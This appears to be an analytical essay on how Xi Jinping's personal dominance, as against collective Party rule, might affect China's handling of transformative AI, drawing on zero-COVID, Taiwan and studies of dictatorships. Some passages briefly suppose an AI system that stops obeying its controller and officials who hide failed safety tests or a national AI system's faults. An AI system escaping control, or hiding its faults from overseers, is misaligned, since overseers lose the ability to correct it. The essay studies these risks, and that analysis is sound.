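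A succession struggle is the least likely time for the AI to arrive, because it would be short. In the example, the chance that the AI arrives in the year Xi leaves or the year after is about 8% under the early forecast and 3% under the late one. A struggle could still be the most dangerous time for it to arrive. Joseph Torigian, in a study of earlier struggles summarised by Asia Society, finds that personal prestige, control over how the leader is chosen and control over the security forces decide who wins. AI could help with the last two, for example by showing one contender whom the others were meeting. Each side would have a reason to seize the main models and computing centres first, and to skip safety tests that might take months. Engineers and company heads could bargain with several sides at once, but they could lose their freedom if they chose the losing side.

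Under the late forecast, transformative AI most likely arrives under an established successor (61%). Asia Society expects a successor to have less power than Xi and to share more of it, at least at first. Major decisions about AI might then really go through committees. But a successor would also inherit the rules that Xi wrote for himself, including the military chairman's power over every major decision, and would have rivals to fear. Xi needed ten years to fill the Standing Committee with his associates, but a successor who got control of advanced AI early might need much less.

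## Xi's personal goals and the Party's interests: zero-COVID and Taiwan

If advanced AI arrived under Xi, its effects would depend partly on whether he wanted the same things as the Party. Party members share his interest in keeping the Party in power, but most of them expect to have careers after he is gone. The table compares what each side has at stake. Nobody outside the leadership knows Xi's private motives, so the last column is an inference from his speeches and conduct.

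| Goal | What Party members have at stake | What Xi has at stake |
|---|---|---|
| The Party's survival | Their posts, and often their safety | The same |
| Careers and privileges | Steady promotion and protection from arbitrary punishment | Little, since insecure officials are easier to control |
| Economic growth | Jobs, local budgets and public support | The means to his other goals, some of which slow growth |
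| Orderly turnover | Vacancies for younger officials and less risk of a succession struggle | The end of his own rule |
| National rejuvenation (the revival of China's wealth, power and standing) by 2049 | A justification for one-party rule | A place in history beside Mao and Deng |
| Taiwan | National pride if unification succeeds, and possibly the Party's fall if a war fails | An achievement that escaped every earlier leader |
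| Technological self-reliance | Protection from foreign sanctions | The same, and a policy he has made his own |

### How Xi came to own zero-COVID

From January 2020 to December 2022, China tried to stamp out every outbreak of Covid-19 with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. For two years this worked well. The economy grew by 2.3% in 2020, when other major economies shrank, and by 8.1% in 2021, according to China Leadership Monitor's *The Covid–19 Pandemic and China’s Economic Slowdown*. *Inferring China’s excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses web searches for mourning and funeral terms in place of death records, and estimates that about 1.48 million fewer people died under the policy than normally would have.

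In February 2020 Xi called for "a people's war" against the virus. The Japan Times (2022) describes this as a fateful decision to take personal ownership of a public health problem. While infections stayed low, zero-COVID served both his reputation and the Party's interests.

### The costs of 2022

The Omicron variant, which reached China in January 2022, spread too fast for the old methods. By April, areas that produced about 40% of the country's output were under some form of lockdown, and growth in the second quarter fell to 0.4%. Growth for the year came to about 3%, according to the IMF (2023), against a target of around 5.5%. Economists measured the damage in different ways:

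- China Leadership Monitor's article estimates that the restrictions took at least 2.3 percentage points off growth in 2022. A slump in the property market did further harm.
- In March 2022 the economist Zheng Michael Song put the cost of the lockdowns then in force at $46 billion a month or more, equal to 3.1% of GDP, Business Standard reported.
- Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The economic cost of locking down like China*, used data on truck traffic. They found that a full month's lockdown cut a city's real income by 54%, and that closing the four largest cities for a month would cut national GDP by 8.7%.

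Local governments paid most of the cost of testing and quarantine while their income from land sales was collapsing. Another year of testing and quarantine would have cost about 700 billion yuan (over $100 billion), according to a Bank of China analysis cited in Pei's *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (2023).

Australia and New Zealand had given up similar policies in 2021, and China's own doctors urged the government to prepare for an exit. Officials did little, which Pei attributes to pressure from Xi and other top leaders. In 2022 the Standing Committee broke its usual secrecy and released summaries of three meetings, each with a speech by Xi on the virus. In March he said that perseverance was victory and threatened to punish officials who let infections get out of control. In May, during Shanghai's two-month lockdown, he said that the Party's nature determined the policy and told members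 to struggle against anyone who questioned it. In July the Politburo said that the costs should be measured in political terms.

After that, an official who stocked up on fever medicine, added hospital beds or pressed old people to get vaccinated could appear to doubt Xi. This was the worst effect of his personal commitment, because these precautions would have been useful even if zero-COVID had continued.

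### The protests and the reversal

The Party Congress gave Xi his third term in October. On 10 November the Standing Committee approved 20 measures that slightly relaxed the zero-COVID rules, though Xi still defended the policy. Later that month, people in many cities protested against lockdowns. RANE's *What China's Zero-COVID U-Turn Means for Xi's Future* (2023) calls these the largest protests since 1989. Some demonstrators in Shanghai shouted "Down with Xi Jinping!", according to The Standard's *Anti lockdown protests tip China*.

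Pei thinks Xi decided to abandon zero-COVID at an unannounced meeting of the Standing Committee on 27 November. The evidence is indirect. The next day, the Party's security chief gathered his officials to carry out recent decisions by the leadership. Officials in a Hangzhou district later mentioned studying the results of an undated Standing Committee meeting. The People's Daily promised on 27 November to maintain zero-COVID unswervingly, but a commentary it published the next day left out that phrase. On 7 December the government lifted most restrictions.

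About nine in ten people in mainland China caught the virus within weeks. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on how many died. The table gives the official count and the main national estimates, most of which measure excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times).

| Method | Deaths | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Official count of Covid-19 deaths in hospitals, to 30 January 2023 | About 81,000 | |
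| Web searches for funeral terms | 713,000 excess deaths | |
| Obituaries, for city residents only | 917,000 excess deaths | 425,000 to 1.45 million |
| Survey of families | 1.35 million excess deaths | |
| Model of the virus's spread | 1.41 million Covid-19 deaths | 1.14 to 1.73 million |
| Web searches and obituaries, for people aged 30 and over | 1.87 million excess deaths | 715,000 to 4.43 million |

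The reviewers rated all the national estimates of excess deaths at high risk of bias because the researchers had no access to official death records. Researchers with such records for one town and one district in Shanghai found more than two and a half times the expected number of deaths. A much lower projection of 153,000 to 249,000 deaths was based on applying fatality rates from South Korea and Hong Kong to China. The official count is almost certainly far too low, but the true figure could be from several hundred thousand to about two million.

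Whether zero-COVID saved lives overall depends on the estimate of deaths after China ended the policy. If 713,000 people died, the policy still saved about 767,000 lives overall. If 1.87 million died, the deaths exceeded the lives saved earlier by about 390,000, although that comparison mixes two methods.

### Whether a collective leadership would have changed course sooner

Pei concludes that the overcentralised system could not correct itself until the end. Under collective leadership, zero-COVID would not have been one man's policy, so a health minister could have planned an exit without seeming disloyal. Leaders responsible for the economy could also have argued more freely that the costs were too high.

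But the leaders waited mainly to avoid a wave of deaths before the Congress, and a collective leadership would have had a Congress to prepare for too. The Standing Committee still included men with ties to Jiang and Hu, and there is no sign that they objected. Under Hu, leaders had avoided questioning one another's policies, so a committee might have let zero-COVID continue without review. China's vaccines were also less effective against Omicron, and a model published in May 2022 projected 1.55 million deaths if the virus spread freely. A collective leadership might therefore not have reopened much earlier, though it would probably have prepared better, with more vaccinations and medicine.

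No published evidence shows that colleagues overruled Xi. The pressure came from a virus that kept spreading despite the controls, local governments that were short of money, and people who would no longer stay at home. Pei thinks the protests mattered less than the economic costs but turned a gradual exit into a sudden one. In South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, a former editor of the Central Party School's newspaper gave the protests more weight, saying that Xi himself had heard the public's demands.

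The reversal shows that events could force Xi to retreat, but not that anyone could punish him for the mistake. RANE's article called it an acute threat to his influence and to a fourth term. Neil Thomas disagreed in ChinaFile's *Where Does Xi Jinping Go from Here?* (2023), arguing that the Congress had left Xi with a strong base despite his errors. Thomas's forecast has proved more accurate. Xi's new strength may even have made the retreat easier, because no rival was left on the Standing Committee to use it against him. Official media never announced that zero-COVID had ended, and by February 2023 the Standing Committee was calling the exit a miracle in human history.

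### Xi's words on Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but China claims it as part of its territory. In October 2013 Xi told Vincent Siew, a former vice president of Taiwan, that the political differences between the two sides had to be resolved step by step. "We cannot continue passing these problems down from one generation to the next," Xi said. He used similar words in a speech in January 2019.

These remarks are the main textual evidence that Xi wants unification in his own lifetime. But CSIS's *What is Beijing’s Timeline for “Reunification” with Taiwan?*, which compares official statements since 1992, finds that earlier leaders said much the same. In 2002 Jiang told the Party Congress that the Taiwan question "must not be allowed to drag on indefinitely". Jiang, Hu and Xi all tied unification to national rejuvenation. In his speeches, Xi places rejuvenation in 2049, when he would be 96. The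 government's 2022 white paper on Taiwan also omits the line about generations.

Xi has a more personal connection to Taiwan than Jiang or Hu had. His father, Xi Zhongxun, helped lead secret efforts at unification in the 1980s, and their failure reportedly troubled him late in life. Fulco (2023), in *Xi Jinping and Taiwan*, retells this history from Joseph Torigian's work, but finds nothing in Xi's first decade in power to suggest that he would readily use force.

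### The dispute over 2027

In 2021 Admiral Phil Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress about the period up to 2027, the centenary of China's army. Two years later the CIA's director, William Burns, said Xi had ordered the army to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. China has never publicly confirmed the order. Many people took 2027 as a date for war, but John Culver points out that American officials have since described it as a date for completing the army's material preparations.

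In March 2026, American intelligence agencies reported that China's leaders did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no "fixed timeline" for unification (Liang, *U.S. Intelligence*, 2026). Some China specialists told The Washington Times (2026) that the assessment was wrong. By October, American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely (The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline*, 2026). They believed that Xi still wanted the army to be ready by 2027, but that the purges had delayed its preparations and Beijing wanted to see who won Taiwan's 2028 election.

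The purges fit poorly with the idea that Xi has a personal deadline for invading Taiwan. A leader determined to attack in 2027 would have had good reason to keep General Zhang Youxia, his most experienced commander, until then. But *Where There Is No Will* (Hõbepappel, 2026) raises the possibility that Xi removed Zhang because Zhang preferred a target of 2035. If so, Xi is in more of a hurry than his generals, but that would not show that he has chosen a date for war. The evidence supports a deadline for readiness much better than a deadline for invasion.

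### Xi's aims as the Party's own

Many specialists would say that Xi and the Party want the same things. Mao wanted Taiwan, and the Party learned the value of technological self-reliance from its nuclear programme long before Xi took power. Pei, in *(Mostly) Old Wine in a New Bottle*, finds that Xi's Taiwan policy mostly continues that of his predecessors and still puts economic development at home first. On this view, Xi pursues the Party's old aims harder, partly because China is now strong enough to do so. An important change, according to Pei, is that since about 2021 Chinese leaders have treated American support for Taiwan as a main obstacle and have accepted greater risks in opposing it. A more hostile relationship with Washington could have produced this change under any leader.

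This view is persuasive about the aims themselves but weaker on how quickly to pursue them and how much to sacrifice for them, since leaders have differed on both. The *Cross Strait Policy Working Paper* notes that Mao wanted rapid unification and that the urgency has varied since. Nearly everyone in the Party also shared the goal of zero-COVID at first, and Xi's commitment mattered only when the policy became more damaging. Xi's interests plainly conflict with the Party's on orderly turnover, because he has stayed in office past the point when his predecessors left.

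### What the two sets of goals would imply for powerful AI

No Chinese leader has published plans for transformative AI, so what follows is inference. Xi and most of the Party would probably agree on using it to raise growth, reduce dependence on foreign technology and prevent unrest. They would be more likely to disagree about automating the state. AI that replaced county officials would strengthen Xi's control over policy, but it would destroy the careers that give cadres a reason to support the Party. A Party that put its members first would keep them in their jobs and give them AI as a tool.

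Xi and the Party could disagree about when to act on Taiwan. If AI gave China a military advantage that its generals expected to last five years, a Party that could wait until 2049 might use it to press Taiwan into talks, and accept it if the talks failed. Xi, who is 73, might see the advantage as his only chance to take Taiwan. An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that China had apparently learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that any invasion must move quickly. If so, AI that seemed likely to bring a fast victory would be especially tempting. But a failed war would ruin Xi's place in history and endanger the Party, and if AI kept making China stronger, waiting would suit them both.

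Zero-COVID suggests a different danger. If Xi staked his reputation on a national AI system, an engineer who planned how to shut it down might seem to doubt him, just as an official who stocked fever medicine in 2022 would have. The engineer could cite Xi's public demand that people keep control of AI as a partial defense. But while anyone in China could see by November 2022 that the virus was spreading, an AI system's faults might appear only in records kept by officials who were afraid to report them.

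## What research on dictators says about recklessness and durability

Zero-COVID is a single case, so it can't show whether personal rule usually produces such mistakes. Political scientists who have studied hundreds of dictatorships since 1945 mostly find that personalist rulers start more conflicts and leave office more violently than leaders who answer to a party. But a dictator's death seldom brings down the regime, and few of the governments in these studies resemble China's.

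### Which dictatorships start wars

Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) sorts dictatorships by whether insiders can punish the leader for a bad decision and whether those insiders are civilians or military officers.

| | Civilian insiders | Military insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Can punish the leader | Machine (communist North Vietnam) | Junta (Argentina during the Falklands War) |
| Cannot punish the leader | Boss (Stalin's Soviet Union) | Strongman (Idi Amin's Uganda) |

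Weeks finds that machines are no more likely than democracies to start military conflicts, while the other three types are more aggressive. Nobody can reliably restrain a boss or a strongman. Civilian officials in a machine can restrain their leader, have careers to protect, and tend to doubt that force will work. Officers in a junta can also restrain their leader but are more willing to fight, so collective leadership alone does not make a government cautious.

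Weeks finds in *Dictators at War and Peace* that personalist leaders are more likely to lose the wars they start, yet some can survive "all but the most serious military defeat". Saddam Hussein lost the war over Kuwait in 1991 but ruled Iraq for another 12 years, until a foreign invasion removed him.

These are correlations, and they could have other explanations. Some dictators have more hostile neighbours, and an ambitious politician may be more likely both to seize personal power and to start a war. Full-scale wars are rare, so researchers usually also count threats and small clashes, which are a poor guide to whether a leader would risk a major war.

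China under Hu was close to a machine. Xi has moved it towards rule by a boss, especially if, as *Why Xi Jinping Is Purging China's Top Leaders* argues, the recent purges revive the court politics of Mao's time. The Lowy Institute's *The move to one-man rule in China and beyond* (2017) warned that fewer constraints could lead Xi to take more risks, and noted that China had already become more aggressive over Taiwan and the South China Sea. But Xi has not started a war in 14 years as leader, so greater personal power has not quickly led to one.

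### How personalist and party regimes end

*New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) covers 280 dictatorships between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It treats a regime as continuous while the basic rules about who can lead and who influences policy stay the same. By this definition, the Party's rule since 1949 is one regime with several leaders.

| | Personalist | Dominant party |
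|---|---|---|
| Typical duration | 8 years | About 23 years |
| Regime endings that involved coercion | More than 80% | More than 60% |
| Leaders exiled, jailed or killed after losing power | 69% | 37% |
| Leaders who escaped these fates when democracy followed | 36% | 80% |
| Leaders who escaped them when a new dictatorship followed | 16% | 36% |
| Chance that democracy follows the regime, since 1990 | About half | About two thirds |

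The 8-year figure is the median for personalist and military regimes combined, and the figure for parties is approximate. Coercion includes coups, uprisings, rebellions and foreign invasions.

A personalist leader's colleagues can seldom punish him for one failure, but he is likely to suffer badly if he loses power. Geddes and colleagues suggest that fear of losing power helps explain why personalist dictators start more wars and rarely negotiate their way out of office. A party leader can more often expect to retire, and the party can hope to compete in later elections. *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2011), which covers 108 countries from 1946 to 2002, argues that parties make democratisation more likely because they can protect the old elite's interests afterwards.

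The table does not prove that personal rule causes violent endings. Geddes and colleagues warn that the conditions that produce a personalist ruler, such as weak institutions, may also make a peaceful exit less likely. A personalist regime is also more likely to end when its ruler goes partly by definition, because they define it by the narrow group around one man.

Party regimes last longer on average, but they can collapse together. Of 16 communist countries in 1988, five soon ceased to exist as states, warlords took over one, five democratised, and the old regime survived in five, including China. Several of the failed regimes had depended on Soviet support, so their collapses were not independent tests of party rule.

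### What happens when a dictator dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, argue that deaths in office rarely open the way to political change. They examined all 79 autocratic leaders who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* gives their main results:

| | Death in office | Other exits |
|---|---|---|
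| Regime still in power a year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime still in power five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year the leader left | 6% | 32% |

When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, power passed smoothly to the prime minister, although the constitution named someone else. The officials around a dead leader have usually supported him until his death. They can lose their privileges by fighting one another, so they have good reason to agree on a successor quickly.

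Comparing a leader's death in office with other exits exaggerates how safe such a death is for the regime. The other exits include coups and revolts, which often happen because the regime is already failing. A leader who dies in office has avoided being overthrown, and his regime may have been stronger to begin with.

The difference between types of dictatorship is more relevant to China. About 22% of highly personalised regimes collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of those with a strong party or another established institution. Most personalised regimes therefore still survived. These percentages rest on few cases. If the 79 leaders were split evenly between the two kinds of regime, about nine personalised regimes would have collapsed, compared with two of the others.

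A regime can also survive the fall of its new leader, as China's did when Hua Guofeng lost power after succeeding Mao. *Institutions as Insurance*, an unpublished paper by Shah, covers the successors of 59 leaders who died in office. In countries with better established ways of choosing leaders, 2 of 30 successors later lost power irregularly, compared with 13 of 29 elsewhere. But half of Shah's measure of succession rules reflects how democratic a country is, so the contrast is weaker evidence about dictatorships than it seems.

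Long-ruling leaders are especially hard to remove. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, studied 181 leaders of 123 authoritarian regimes between 1992 and 2019, leaving out monarchies. Among personalist leaders with at least 20 years in power, 40% died in office and 20% fell to protests. Half of those who were also 65 or older died in office. Colleagues rarely removed such leaders unless mass protests were already under way.

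Xi will reach 20 years in power in late 2032, so these figures don't fully apply to him yet. A closer comparison may be the 13 authoritarian leaders who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009. Twelve of them stayed for at least another decade or died in office. The same article includes one warning for Xi. President Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria dismissed many senior generals in 2018, and the army did not save him when mass protests broke out the next year.

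### Why leaders don't hear bad news

A dictator can punish anyone who displeases him, which gives advisers a reason to hide failures. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the result the dictator's dilemma: the ruler has great power but never knows the true state of the country. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, turns this into a mathematical model. In its simplest form, the dictator pursues one goal:

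dv = α(−v + e)dt + σdW

de = −k g(e, v)dt

Here v is the gap between the real result and the plan, and e is the part of that gap that advisers hide, so the dictator sees only v − e. The number α measures how strongly he responds to the reported gap, and σdW stands for random shocks such as bad weather. In the second equation, k sets how fast deception grows, and the function g makes that growth depend on the country's difficulties and the lies already told.

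Suppose the plan calls for 100 tonnes of grain and farmers harvest 90. The real gap is −10, but advisers hide half of it, so e is −5 and the dictator sees a gap of −5. He sends half as much help as the farms need. The next harvest is 88, but the advisers now hide 8 tonnes of the 12-tonne shortfall, so he sees a gap of −4. He thinks his policy is working although the harvest has fallen.

An adviser who then told the truth would have to report a sudden fall of 8 tonnes and explain it. Putkaradze therefore assumes that advisers never shrink their lies. Under this assumption, the dictator has effective control for a few months to a year, and then the system declines for many years while he barely notices. The model can match Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940, but this is a single case from a period of extraordinary upheaval. The result also depends heavily on the assumption, because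 the system becomes more stable when Putkaradze lets careful advisers withdraw small lies.

Appointments can make the problem worse. A leader who fears rivals chooses advisers partly for loyalty, so they may be less competent. Less competent advisers have more failures to hide and fewer prospects if they lose his favour. The 2017 Lowy Institute article adds that an unconstrained leader can change policy on a whim, so subordinates may not know which facts he will want to hear next month.

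Party rule does not guarantee honest information. A provincial secretary can exaggerate economic growth to please one leader or seven. Another powerful leader helps if they have separate information and can use it safely.

### How far the findings apply to China

Many of the personalist regimes in these studies governed poor countries and did not last long. The Chinese Communist Party was founded in 1921 and has members in about a quarter of Chinese families, according to Good Authority. Some dictators got rid of the experienced officials in weaker parties, but Xi cannot easily do that to the Communist Party.

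A dataset that ends in 2010 and labels China a party regime would also miss much of what changed afterwards. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that researchers should study the gradual concentration of power because fixed labels hide it. China under Xi has a dominant leader inside an old party, so neither column of the table on regime endings fits it well.

The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao are better comparisons. The Soviet party lasted 38 years after Stalin's death, and the Chinese one has lasted 50 years since Mao's. These are only two cases, but they make it hard to believe that China would collapse simply because Xi died. They are less reassuring about recklessness, since both leaders imposed disastrous policies on their parties.

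We can therefore infer little about China from the short life of the typical personalist regime. The finding on war is somewhat more useful, because the weakness of a leader's colleagues can matter in a large country as well as a small one. The problem of officials hiding bad news probably applies best to China. It can arise wherever a leader can end officials' careers and they know it, and it already occurred in China during zero-COVID.

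### Haste and the use of a military lead

None of these studies measures whether dictators deploy unsafe technology. The closest evidence is about nuclear weapons, which Good Authority lists among the risky projects that personalist dictatorships are most likely to pursue. A leader like Xi could order a ministry to deploy a new AI system by a fixed date, and the engineers might hide failed safety tests to meet the deadline. If a committee set the deadline, a member responsible for electricity or the police could object that his own department would bear the consequences of an accident.

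A personal ruler might still be more cautious about losing control of AI. Xi has more to lose than a minister if a system stops obeying him, so he might insist on tests of control even while neglecting other dangers. Committee members who each wanted credit for a fast result could also rush, especially if they thought the United States was ahead. Personal rule probably raises the risk of haste, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on war.

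Suppose China's leader is deciding whether to attack Taiwan and values victory at 10 units. If his colleagues would remove him after a defeat, he might count defeat as a loss of 40 units, and attacking would make sense only if the chance of victory was above 80%. If nobody could punish him and he counted defeat as a loss of 10, a chance above 50% would be enough. An AI system that raised the chance of victory from 40% to 60% would therefore give him a reason to attack only if nobody could punish him for losing.

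The example leaves out the danger that defeat would bring down the regime. Xi might fear this enough to avoid a war. Once he was losing, though, the same fear could make him escalate, because he might not survive a settlement that saved the country. Generals might also hide an AI system's weaknesses from him, which would make his estimate of 60% wrong.

### Correcting errors and replacing the leader

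AI could give a ruler information that advisers now withhold. Putkaradze mentions research on dictators who use AI and internet control to get such information. In the grain example, satellite images could reveal the missing 10 tonnes directly. AI would help where a machine can measure the result.

It would be smaller where the AI system itself was at fault. A national freight-planning system might, for example, underestimate how much coal northern cities needed in winter. Its managers could blame the weather or the railways, then adjust the reports to protect the project. Under a working collective leadership, the leader responsible for energy could order a separate test and gain politically by exposing the fault. Under Xi, the same leader would first have to ask whether Xi had praised the system. Committees correct errors faster only if their members dare to compete in this way.

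Regimes usually survive a leader's death because officials and officers need one another and rally around a new leader. If AI had replaced most of them, fewer people would have the experience, standing or motive to arrange a succession. A system built to obey Xi alone could become useless when he died, or control of it could pass to whichever technician could change its instructions. Such a regime might therefore be less likely to survive than the historical rate of almost 80% for personalised regimes suggests.

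It might instead be too pessimistic, because an AI system could make choosing an heir safer by keeping the name secret and transferring control only after the leader's death. Xi would still have to trust the system to carry out the transfer, and trust the people who maintained it not to read the name early.

The Party has no settled alternative to Xi. According to *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (Yang, 2026), official media announced on 24 November that Chen Jining, the Shanghai Party secretary and a Politburo member, was under investigation. Some observers had considered Chen a promising successor.

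### Why lasting party rule could be worse

Personal rule, unlike party rule, ends when the ruler dies. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression tends to ease in the five years after authoritarian leaders leave, most of all after long-serving personalist ones. This may be partly because repression rises towards the end of such leaders' rule and then returns to normal. Successors also have less reason than the ruler did to defend his mistakes. Khrushchev relaxed Stalin's repression, and Deng abandoned much of what Mao had done.

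A party can keep the same aim for generations. If the Chinese Communist Party used AI to suppress a religion or a language, the death of one leader would not prompt it to reconsider. Every new leader would have risen through the organisation carrying out the policy, and might owe his career to it. Collective decisions could make the policy more competent as well as more durable.

Until now, dictatorships could fail because soldiers refused to shoot, senior officials defected, protesters found leaders, corruption weakened the state or younger officials stopped believing in the official doctrine. AI could make each of these less likely by watching officials, replacing soldiers and teaching the doctrine without changing it. A ruling party that no longer feared an uprising would also have less reason to negotiate a transition to democracy.

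A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Assume that AI removes every cause of collapse except the death of a leader, and that each leader rules for 25 years and then dies. Apply the 22% and 6% risks of collapse from the study of leaders' deaths:

| Period | Deaths | Personalised regime survives | Institutionalised regime survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 4 | 37% | 78% |
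| 200 years | 8 | 14% | 61% |

The risks in the table come from a world without advanced AI, so the table is only an illustration. A long-lived party that corrected its errors and left people alone would do less harm than a brief personal dictatorship that started a nuclear war. The party's longer survival is a disadvantage only if its aims are bad and it cannot or will not change them.

The argument also assumes that the party continues to govern collectively. If AI did the work of party officials, the group in charge could shrink to a small committee and then to one person. Even without AI, Stalin and Mao both came to dominate parties that had rules for collective decisions.
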